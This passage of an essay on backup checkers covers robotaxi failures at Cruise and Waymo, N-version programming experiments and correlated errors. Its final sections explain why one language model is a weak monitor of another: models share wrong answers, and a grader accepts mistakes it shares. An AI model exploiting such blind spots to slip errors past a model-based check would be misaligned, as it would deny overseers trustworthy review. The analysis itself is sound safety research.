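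An earlier warning would have given Uber's operator more time. The sensors had detected Herzberg 4.4 seconds before the software registered an emergency, and an alert about an object it could not classify might have made the operator look up. But people learn to ignore alerts that are often false, as the crews who dismissed their stall warnings show. Uber also made changes that relied less on the operator. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when reclassifying it, the car could brake hard to make a crash less severe, and the Volvo's own safety systems stayed on. The NTSB judged that leaving those systems on reduced the risk, because they could act without waiting for a person.

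The case for clearer displays rests on accident analysis rather than trials. BEA asked regulators to consider requiring an indicator of the angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which would have shown the Air France crew that they were stalling even without a reliable airspeed. It also questioned whether guidance bars should reappear automatically after a fault. Both ideas address ways the cockpit could have misled the crew, but BEA did not test whether startled pilots would read the new indicator correctly. Taking the driver out of the car removes the bored supervisor, but companies that do so still use remote helpers, who have to understand a situation they have not been watching.

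## Driverless taxis: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025 and 2026

A driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel, so its human backup works from an office, often in another state. When the software can't identify what it has detected, it can send a question to a *remote assistant*, who looks at the car's video and replies. The assistant advises the software but does not steer, and is involved only when the software sends a question. The arrangement fails if the software acts when it should have sent a question, if nobody is free to answer, or if the answer is wrong, and all three have happened on American streets.

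### Cruise: a collision the software misread

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, a woman stepped onto the far crosswalk against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her, stopped, and then set off again with her underneath. The Nissan's driver fled, and the woman survived with severe injuries.

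Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, pieced together the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned.

| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the pedestrian will cross the car's lane. The car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider that they might collide |
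| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, apart from brief detections |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead. Braking now would avoid her |
| −0.25 | The software orders the car to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. The software records a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
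| Within 5 | A remote assistant connects |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The software classified the collision as a side impact, using tracking data from just before it happened. Those data were poor, partly because the car's body hid the woman from its laser sensors. The car then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a side impact, to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop meant to reduce the risk of another crash. It could have continued for up to 100 feet, but it stopped sooner because a wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion.

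Cruise's technical report conceded that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Such a driver would also have seen a woman struck in the next lane and then disappear in front of the bonnet, which would have been good reason to think she was under the car. Her feet and lower legs were visible to the car's left-hand camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify them as part of a person. Like Uber's software in Tempe, it had lost its record of a pedestrian who was still there.

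It is less clear that a human driver would have done better before the impact. Koopman notes that some drivers would have braked or swerved on seeing the Nissan hit her, but few could have reacted in the last three quarters of a second. Real drivers are also not always alert, as the Nissan's driver showed by braking only after hitting her.

The remote assistants, contractors in Arizona, could not prevent the dragging because the car had moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for their approval before moving again. He suspects Cruise wanted its cars to clear the road quickly because earlier breakdowns had blocked traffic and drawn heavy criticism. He was judging with hindsight and from partly redacted reports, but his recommendation only requires the software to register that it has hit something that might be a person, which it had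 already done when it braked. The software would not need to recognise that the person was trapped.

A Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 behaved more as Koopman recommends. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately, and a remote assistant called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. In the Cruise case, a bystander made the emergency call, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors did.

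California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks after the crash. Cruise had failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging, and Koopman thinks this did more than the crash to shut the service down. Cruise recalled 950 cars and later stopped operating.

### Waymo: the San Francisco blackout

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had the opposite problem two years later, when its cars waited for people who did not answer in time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo ran more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, according to Jacobs in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*.

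Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The outage caused a spike in these requests and then a backlog, and cars waiting for a reply added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service, brought its cars back to their depots in waves, and resumed a day later.

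San Francisco supervisors questioned Waymo in March 2026. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reports 63 cases of cars stopped in intersections, some of which allegedly blocked emergency vehicles. Waymo disclosed that about 70 assistants were on duty at any given time for its whole fleet, then more than 2,500 cars in five metropolitan areas. Officials had also struggled to reach the company that night until the mayor called personally.

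Waymo attributes the delays to overloaded assistants. CBS News also reports that the 5G mobile network failed, so cars lost contact with the company. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, had raised both possibilities before Waymo published its account. He added that a poor system for sorting requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who answered requests in the wrong order might clear a car to move while another car still blocked it.

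Both explanations can be true, since some of the 63 cars may have been in a queue while others had no signal. None of these accounts gives the number of cars affected by each cause, which matters because the two causes need different remedies. Extra assistants would shorten a queue, but they could not reach a car without a connection, which a second mobile network would restore.

### Seventy people and 800 cars

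An illustrative calculation shows how quickly the assistants could have fallen behind. It assumes that each check takes 30 seconds and that all 800 Bay Area cars ask at once:

- 70 assistants × 2 checks a minute = 140 checks a minute
- 800 requests ÷ 140 a minute ≈ 5.7 minutes

The last car would wait nearly six minutes, possibly in the middle of an intersection.

On an ordinary day, the same 70 people would have plenty of time to spare. If each of 2,500 cars requests help once an hour, and their problems are unrelated, about 42 requests arrive each minute and keep about 21 assistants busy. The number of busy assistants would sometimes rise by chance to 30 or so, but almost never to 70. After months of such days, a manager could reasonably conclude that the company had too many assistants.

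That conclusion depends on the cars needing help at unrelated times, but a blackout makes hundreds of them need it at once. Suppose each of the 800 cars needs a check after every four minutes of driving. If nobody had to wait, they would send about 178 requests a minute, more than the 140 that the assistants can clear even with no calls from other cities. The queue would grow until each car was stopped for about 1.7 minutes in every 5.7, so about 240 cars would be standing still at any moment. If the cars needed a check only every ten minutes, there would be hardly any queue. A backup can therefore work well in small emergencies and fail in a large one. Waymo says its confirmation checks had been effective in smaller outages.

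Human drivers were stuck in the gridlock too, and police had to direct traffic. But a human driver can cross at a dark signal without waiting for permission from one of 70 staff. Doubling the staff to 140 would cut the illustrative wait to about three minutes, but most of them would have little to do on a normal day. Waymo chose to reduce the number of questions sent to staff by updating every car with information about power outages, so that the cars could cross at dark signals more decisively.

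### School buses: a wrong answer from a person

All American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By 5 December 2025, the Austin school district knew of 20 cases that school year in which a Waymo car had illegally passed a stopped school bus, and Atlanta's schools knew of six, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

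According to the recall papers quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025), the problem came from a rule that Waymo's cars should not hold up priority vehicles, which included school buses. A car that had correctly stopped for a bus could then calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. The recall of 3,067 cars was a software update, which Waymo had finished by 17 November. One of Austin's 20 citations came after the update.

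NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a remote assistant's mistake on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's software sent a query to an assistant in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

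The software had stopped correctly and sent a sensible question to a human assistant, whose answer turned a correct decision into a wrong one. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not yet determined why the assistant gave that answer. Five human drivers passed the same bus, four of them before the assistant replied, so an ordinary driver might not have done better.

Another Waymo car passed a stopped Austin bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began examining whether the recall had worked. Most known violations had occurred after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told the newspaper that it had made significant improvements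 and had received no citations since March 2026.

### More human backup, or less

After the blackout, Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher and former adviser to NHTSA, called for federal regulation of remote operations. She told Reuters that remote staff exist for the moments when the automated system does not respond as it should, so she wants the government to make sure that companies have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. She and Koopman also want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries about an earthquake, when blocked streets would do far more harm.

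When a company provides too little backup, public emergency workers also have to deal with its stuck cars. By March 2026, police officers or firefighters had moved stuck Waymo cars at least six times, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). On a Bay Area freeway in August 2025, a highway patrol officer drove one to a car park about half an hour after the call for help.

Billy Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, draws the opposite conclusion, that less human interference would make the cars safer. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection, and that the trouble arose because regulators had required one. He thinks people do not trust the cars to act alone in an emergency.

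Waymo's account supports part of this, since requests for human confirmation caused the backlog and the company responded by reducing the need for them. The wrong answer in Austin also shows that a human check can do harm. But Waymo says it introduced the confirmation checks itself, as a precaution in its early days, so regulators were not responsible for that part. And the Cruise car did its worst damage when it acted without waiting for a human.

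Whether a car should wait for human help depends largely on what happens during the wait. Staying still for a minute is usually safer if the car has just hit something that may be a person, but in a busy intersection it can block an ambulance. Smith proposes that, until help arrives, a car should at minimum either continue safely or reach a safe stopping place. A car that simply pauses in a live lane, where a human driver would not, should not count as highly automated. This standard would help when the office is overloaded or the connection is lost. It is also compatible with Cummings's proposal, because some cars will still need human help. Neither proposal deals with an assistant who gives the wrong answer.

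### Repairs that held and failures that came back

On 4 July 2026, about a dozen Waymo cars got stuck in San Francisco after a fireworks display. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) blames traffic, crowds and unexpected road closures. Some cars stood so long that their batteries ran out, and remote guidance could no longer get them moving. Waymo's roadside crew removed some of them and tow trucks took the rest. Trock (2026), in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam*, adds that clearing the cars took several hours and that two other Waymo cars caught fire after driving over fireworks. Nobody was hurt.

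A human taxi driver could have been caught in the same jam. But cars that run the same software and drive into the same crowd are likely to need rescuing at the same time. A roadside crew large enough for scattered breakdowns then has too many cars to help at once, as the assistants did in the blackout.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio slowed for a flooded road but then drove into it. Waymo restricted its cars in bad weather the same day and recalled 3,791 of them, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports. A car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, Waymo suspended its San Francisco service during heavy rain because cars were stopping in or near the water and blocking intersections, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).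 A car that enters floodwater can be swept away, but making cars stop for water more often can make them block traffic, and correcting that can make them more likely to drive into water again.

Waymo's cars had even more trouble with closed freeway lanes. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports at least 13 cases of Waymo cars driving into closed construction zones, after which the company took its cars off freeways in May and recalled 3,871 of them. The cars were back on freeways by the autumn, and eight more entered closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. California then banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways, and Waymo withdrew them from freeways in the rest of the country.

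In one of the incidents behind the ban, a Waymo car tried to get past a "traffic break", in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold traffic back. Hogan recalls in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that he didn't know what a traffic break was when he first encountered one, but he stayed behind the police because they plainly did not want to be overtaken. He had no more experience of the situation than the software did, but he could infer what the officers wanted.

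A crash on 8 May had a cause closer to the Cruise case. A police officer directing traffic by hand signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Passing vehicles then hid the officer, the intersection looked clear, and the car moved forward into another vehicle. Waymo found that the software had not reliably kept following the instruction once the officer was out of sight.

| Problem | Waymo's repair | What happened next |
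|---|---|---|
| School buses | Software update by 17 November 2025 | Recurred until at least March 2026. No citations since, according to Waymo |
| Dark traffic signals | Fleet-wide update after the December 2025 blackout | It would take another large outage to test it |
| Flooded roads | Software and map restrictions in April 2026 | Recurred in Atlanta. Cars blocked flooded streets in San Francisco in November |
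| Closed freeway lanes | Freeway restrictions in May 2026 and a recall in June | Recurred 11 times in October and November. No permanent repair by 20 November |
| Police hand signals | Software update by 6 November 2026 | Waymo knows of one crash, which happened before the update |

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) describes the last recalls, each of which covered 4,488 cars. Because the cars share their software, Waymo could update them all within weeks, far faster than anyone could retrain several thousand human drivers. But an update only helps if engineers have correctly identified the situations in which the software fails, and they seem to have defined those situations too narrowly for floods and closed lanes.

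### Crash rates against human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars have a strong safety record. Waymo's latest figures show that they had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026, in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). The table shows this result beside those of two other studies.

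| Study | Driverless miles | Measure | Reduction against human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, to June 2026 | 271.3 million | Crashes with any injury | 82% |
| | | Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% |
| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 2021 to 2024 | about 50 million | Crashes a person would probably report to police | 68% |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 81% |
| Swiss Re with Waymo | 25.3 million | Insurance claims for property damage | 88% |
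| | | Insurance claims for injury | 92% |

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It counts every injury crash its cars are involved in, whoever was at fault. It raises the human injury rate to allow for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Even without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles, and Waymo's would be about 74 per cent lower.

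Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals by treating crashes as random events that occur at a steady average rate. Its injury rate implies about 182 crashes. If the human benchmark is exact, the same method gives an interval of roughly 79 to 85 per cent for the reduction. For serious crashes, the 95 per cent reduction is based on only about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58, so the interval is wider, from about 85 to 99 per cent. Waymo has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026).

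These intervals account for chance but not for bias in the human benchmark, which varies widely between cities. In data to March 2026, the human injury rate was 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.42 in Los Angeles, while Waymo's rates were 0.70 and 0.91. Waymo's rate was therefore 90 per cent lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 62 per cent lower in Los Angeles, and the gap between those reductions is mostly due to the difference in human rates. If San Francisco's human drivers were as safe as those in Los Angeles, Waymo's rate there would still be about 71 per cent lower than theirs.

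The best independent check comes from the IIHS, a research body funded by American car insurers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that the IIHS found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. In Austin, however, Clubic notes that Waymo's crash rate was 4 per cent higher than the human one. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* (2026) points out that the study supports Waymo's results but does not verify the later and much larger total.

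Some critics, cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), say that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. The Swiss Re study addresses much of this criticism by comparing Waymo with drivers of the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 86 per cent fewer property claims and 90 per cent fewer injury claims than those drivers. Swiss Re did that study together with Waymo, so it is not fully independent.

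Others object that the average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. That average is the right comparison for a city that wants to know how robotaxis change its roads today, but it does not show that Waymo's software drives more safely than an alert professional. The benchmark also does not match Waymo's driving by time of day, and the cities have almost no snow. Waymo's cars often travel empty between rides, which leaves fewer people inside to be hurt, but that can't explain why injury crashes fell by 93 per cent for pedestrians and 86 per cent for cyclists.

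Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies by type of crash. Up to June 2026, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. In the data to March, its cars had only 48 per cent fewer rear-end crashes than human drivers would have had. A car can do less to prevent another driver from hitting it from behind, but the way it drives may contribute. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a crash in Phoenix in which a Waymo car braked and changed lanes for a dog, possibly so suddenly that it surprised the driver behind.

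Infobae also reports Koopman's objection that overall totals can hide unusual failures and minor incidents. A crash rate counts collisions, so a car that stands in an intersection or illegally passes a school bus does not affect it unless something gets hit. IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars have been safer than human drivers on a limited scale, but warns that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

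An average over past miles is also a weak guide to the risk of a failure that affects the whole fleet at once. If a software fault caused a serious crash in one of every 100 cars before Waymo could stop them, a fleet of 4,000 would have 40 serious crashes in a day. Waymo estimates that it has avoided 55 serious crashes in all its years of driving. No such fleet-wide failure has happened, and Waymo can order all its cars off the road, as it did in San Francisco, if they are still connected.

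## N-version programming: when a second, different checker helps

Waymo's cars run the same software, so they share its faults, and a second copy in each car would only repeat the same wrong answer. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed *N-version programming* to get around this problem. N teams each write a program from the same specification, a document describing what the program must do. The programs run side by side on the same inputs, and a simple voter compares their outputs and passes on the majority answer.

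Two programs can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, but the disagreement can still trigger a safe response. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red when the programs disagreed.

The method is appealing because reliable programs will very rarely fail on the same input if their failures are independent. Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, its best-known advocate, suggested that combining versions that hadn't gone through the usual testing might raise reliability and cut costs. Another proposal was to buy the programs by mail order from hobbyists.

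### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program in Pascal. The program had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. They told the students not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email.

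Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the students' programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs.

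| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,255 |

If the versions had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson divided the difference between the observed and expected numbers by the standard deviation expected under independence, and got 100.5. Any value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

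Programs written on opposite sides of the country could still fail on many of the same inputs. Version 3, from Virginia, failed on 2,297 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together on about two inputs, but they did so on 325.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form, which is either 0 or 180 degrees if they are in line. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first one failed too. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the experiment's limited precision. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the students' grasp of geometry and numerical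 analysis, and thought the specification was clear.

Voting still helped a great deal. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate of 700 per million inputs for one program and 40 per million for three programs that vote, about a 17-fold improvement. But based on the individual failure rates, an average trio would have failed only about once in a million inputs if the failures had been independent.

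### The dispute

Avizienis and several of his former students argued that the experiment had not tested N-version programming as they practised it. They called the student programmers' process casual and the testing inadequate, and said the problem was too small to allow much diversity. In their own experiment at UCLA, six teams had written flight-control software in six languages. Among the 82 faults removed before the programs were accepted, only one pair was identical.

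Knight and Leveson replied that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had measured how often its programs failed together. They also objected that the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and dictated the algorithms, which left the teams little room to differ. NASA had since analysed 20 programs developed by a method close to UCLA's. John Kelly, one of the critics, worked on that study, which also found that the programs did not fail independently.

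Later experiments suggest that the critics were partly right about the importance of the development process. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, reports that voting among three programs cut the average failure rate only fourfold in the NASA experiment. In a later flight-control experiment with stricter development rules and much more testing, voting cut the rate about thirteenfold. Careful work reduces the number of shared faults, but nobody in this dispute produced evidence that it makes failures independent. Knight and Leveson had claimed only that failures were not independent for the problem they had set.

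### Why separate programs fail together

Two teams can work in isolation and still write programs that fail on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee explained why in 1985, with a model that Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) describe in *Modelling software design diversity*. The model starts from the collection of all programs that a team might write from a given specification. The *difficulty* of an input *x*, written θ(*x*), is the chance that a program drawn at random from this collection fails on *x*.

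If two teams work separately, their programs are two independent draws. The chance that both fail on a particular input is therefore θ(*x*) × θ(*x*). In use, nobody knows which input will come next, so the overall chance is the average of θ² across all inputs. By the definition of variance:

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the value we would get if the programs failed independently. The second is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. When one program fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

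Littlewood and Miller generalised this in 1989 to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. If method A fails at an average rate *p*ᴬ and method B at *p*ᴮ:

chance that both fail = *p*ᴬ × *p*ᴮ + covariance of θᴬ and θᴮ

The covariance measures how much the two difficulties vary together across inputs. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B.

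Suppose two checkers each fail on 5 per cent of inputs, made up of failures on 41 per cent of a hard tenth and 1 per cent of the rest. If the hard tenth is the same for both, they fail together on about 1.7 per cent of inputs (0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01²).

| Inputs the second checker finds hard | Both fail | Second fails, given that the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| The same tenth as the first | 1.7% | 34% |
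| A tenth unrelated to the first's | 0.25% | 5% |
| A tenth that never overlaps with the first's | 0.09% | 2% |

The chance that both checkers fail can also be calculated from the correlation, *r*, between their failures. If each checker has the same failure rate *p*, the chance is *p*² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 5 per cent and *r* at 0.3, that is 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.0475, or again about 1.7 per cent. Even a correlation of 0.3 makes joint failures nearly seven times as common as they would be if the checkers failed independently.

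Some inputs are hard because of the structure of the problem, regardless of what the programmers know. Suppose a program must raise an alarm if any one of several conditions holds. A mistake in calculating one condition affects the output only when all the others are false, because otherwise the alarm is raised anyway. Unrelated mistakes in two programs will therefore show up on the same inputs. If the other conditions are all false for one input in ten, joint failures will be ten times as common as they would be if the programs failed independently. Bishop points out that the missile problem contained many such rules and suggests that it may have been close to a worst case.

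Negative covariance is also possible. In an experiment with reactor-protection software, Bishop's team found pairs of faults in which one program could be wrong only by outputting 1 and the other only by outputting 0, so those faults could never make both programs fail at once. But Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real project, where engineers have only two or three versions and cannot estimate the difficulty of each input.

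The formula also implies that a less accurate second checker can be better than a more accurate one. If the second checker fails 15 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, both fail on 0.75 per cent of inputs, compared with 1.7 per cent for a second checker that fails only 5 per cent of the time but is similar to the first. However, the less accurate checker will raise more false disagreements, which somebody has to resolve.

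### A person and a machine

The model applies to any two decision-makers, such as two doctors who read the same mammogram or a person who checks a machine. People and machines often struggle for different reasons. A bored supervisor may miss an ordinary pedestrian that the software detects, and the software may misclassify a pedestrian with a bicycle whom any attentive person would recognise. But some conditions, such as fog, make the task harder for both. On altered photographs, the kappa between people and OpenCLIP was 0.28, close to the correlation of 0.3 in the example, so a person and a machine can be far from independent even before either influences the other.

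Influence makes matters worse. Suppose a person and a machine each fail 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, so that both are wrong on 0.25 per cent of cases. Now let the person see the machine's answer first and accept it without thinking 30 per cent of the time:

- 30% of the machine's errors pass because the person does not check them
- the person checks the other 70% and misses 5% of those, which is another 3.5%
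- 5% × 33.5% ≈ 1.7% of all cases end with both wrong

This amount of automation bias does as much damage as a correlation of 0.3 between two checkers who never communicate. The person's own error rate is still 5 per cent, so a manager who looked only at accuracy would not notice the problem.

Both effects seem to be present in the study by Shi and colleagues. Unassisted raters did much worse than usual on the items the model got wrong, so people and the model already found many of the same items hard. Raters who saw the model's leading answers did even worse on those items.

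Even when two checkers make independent errors, the second helps only if someone can act on a disagreement. Two independent checkers that each fail 5 per cent of the time will disagree on 9.5 per cent of yes-or-no questions. A railway can turn its signals red each time, which causes some delay, but an aircraft can't stop in the air. Stopping can also cause problems on roads, as it did when hundreds of cars stopped to wait for an answer during the San Francisco blackout.

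### Two language models

Companies can now cheaply use one language model to check another's work, and a model from a different company might seem different enough to be a suitable checker. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
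|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published link between them.

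These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they are not joint failure rates. They give the share of those errors that comparing the two models' answers would miss. If two models each fail 5 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 1.7 per cent of questions. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 per cent of those questions, they agree on a wrong answer for about 1 per cent of all questions.

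Random guessing is also a low baseline for agreement. Question writers choose wrong options that look plausible, so people who err would probably agree more than a third of the time too. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two accurate models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. Such mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, but probably not the effect of sharing a company or a design.

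Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade another's. The grading model accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake, so it overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrated stronger models because it rejected their correct answers to questions it had answered wrongly.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77, and was slightly higher without the questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3.

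For three equally accurate forecasters, the formula for the variance of an average shows what this means:

error variance of the average = error variance of one forecaster × (1 + 2*r*) ÷ 3

Averaging three people with a correlation of 0.2 cuts the variance by 53 per cent, while averaging three models with a correlation of 0.77 cuts it by only 15 per cent. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions. Events that nobody could have foreseen make all forecasters err in the same direction, so correlations will be higher on a set of questions with many surprises.

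The closest parallel to the 1986 experiment is *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI coding agents. Agents from five companies wrote 69 programs, 23 each in Pascal, Python and Rust. Forty-eight passed the acceptance test. Out of a million inputs, 429 made two or more of these 48 programs fail, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

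Using different programming languages hardly helped. Shape of Code counts 426 inputs on which at least two Pascal programs failed together, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. Since there were only 429 such inputs in all, at least 416 of them must have caused two or more programs in each language to fail. The researchers traced the shared faults to a few weaknesses in the specification, the same one whose clarity Knight and Leveson had defended. Majority voting still reduced failures considerably, as it had in 1986.

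A second model is therefore useful mainly for catching mistakes particular to the first. It is a poor safeguard against an ambiguous instruction or a common misconception, and its agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right. The models in the question-answering and forecasting studies are no longer the best available. If the link between accuracy and shared errors still holds, newer models will make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

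### Choosing the second checker

Engineers who need a backup look first for one that uses different information. *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity*, by Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky, describes nuclear plants with parallel channels that each read plant data separately and can each shut the reactor down. Aircraft designers can measure speed or altitude with instruments that work on different physical principles. Air France 447 had three airspeed probes, but they all worked the same way and ice blocked all three.

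The backup should also use a different method. Canada's CANDU reactors have two different computer systems, each with its own shutdown mechanism, so no voter has to choose between their outputs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, by Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, applies the same reasoning to looking for faults before a program goes into use. How much two techniques help in combination depends on how well each works and whether they miss the same faults.

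Finally, engineers look for shared causes, which may lie outside both checkers. Two programs that correctly follow a mistaken specification will agree on the wrong answer. Boeing decided against separately written software for its 777 partly because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the contact between software and systems engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Airbus did use different software on its A320, and both companies used more than one type of processor in each aircraft.

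By these criteria, a second language model that reads the same prompt is a weak checker, because it has the same information, works in a similar way and has probably learned from much of the same text. Running the first model's code, or looking up a figure in the original document, adds information that neither model had. Tests can also miss faults. Knight and Leveson cite a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

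Engineers have to measure how often two checkers fail together, however different the checkers look, and this takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99 per cent confidence in a failure rate no higher than one in 1,000 requires about 4,600 consecutive tests without a failure. For one in a million, the figure is about 4.6 million. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems need.

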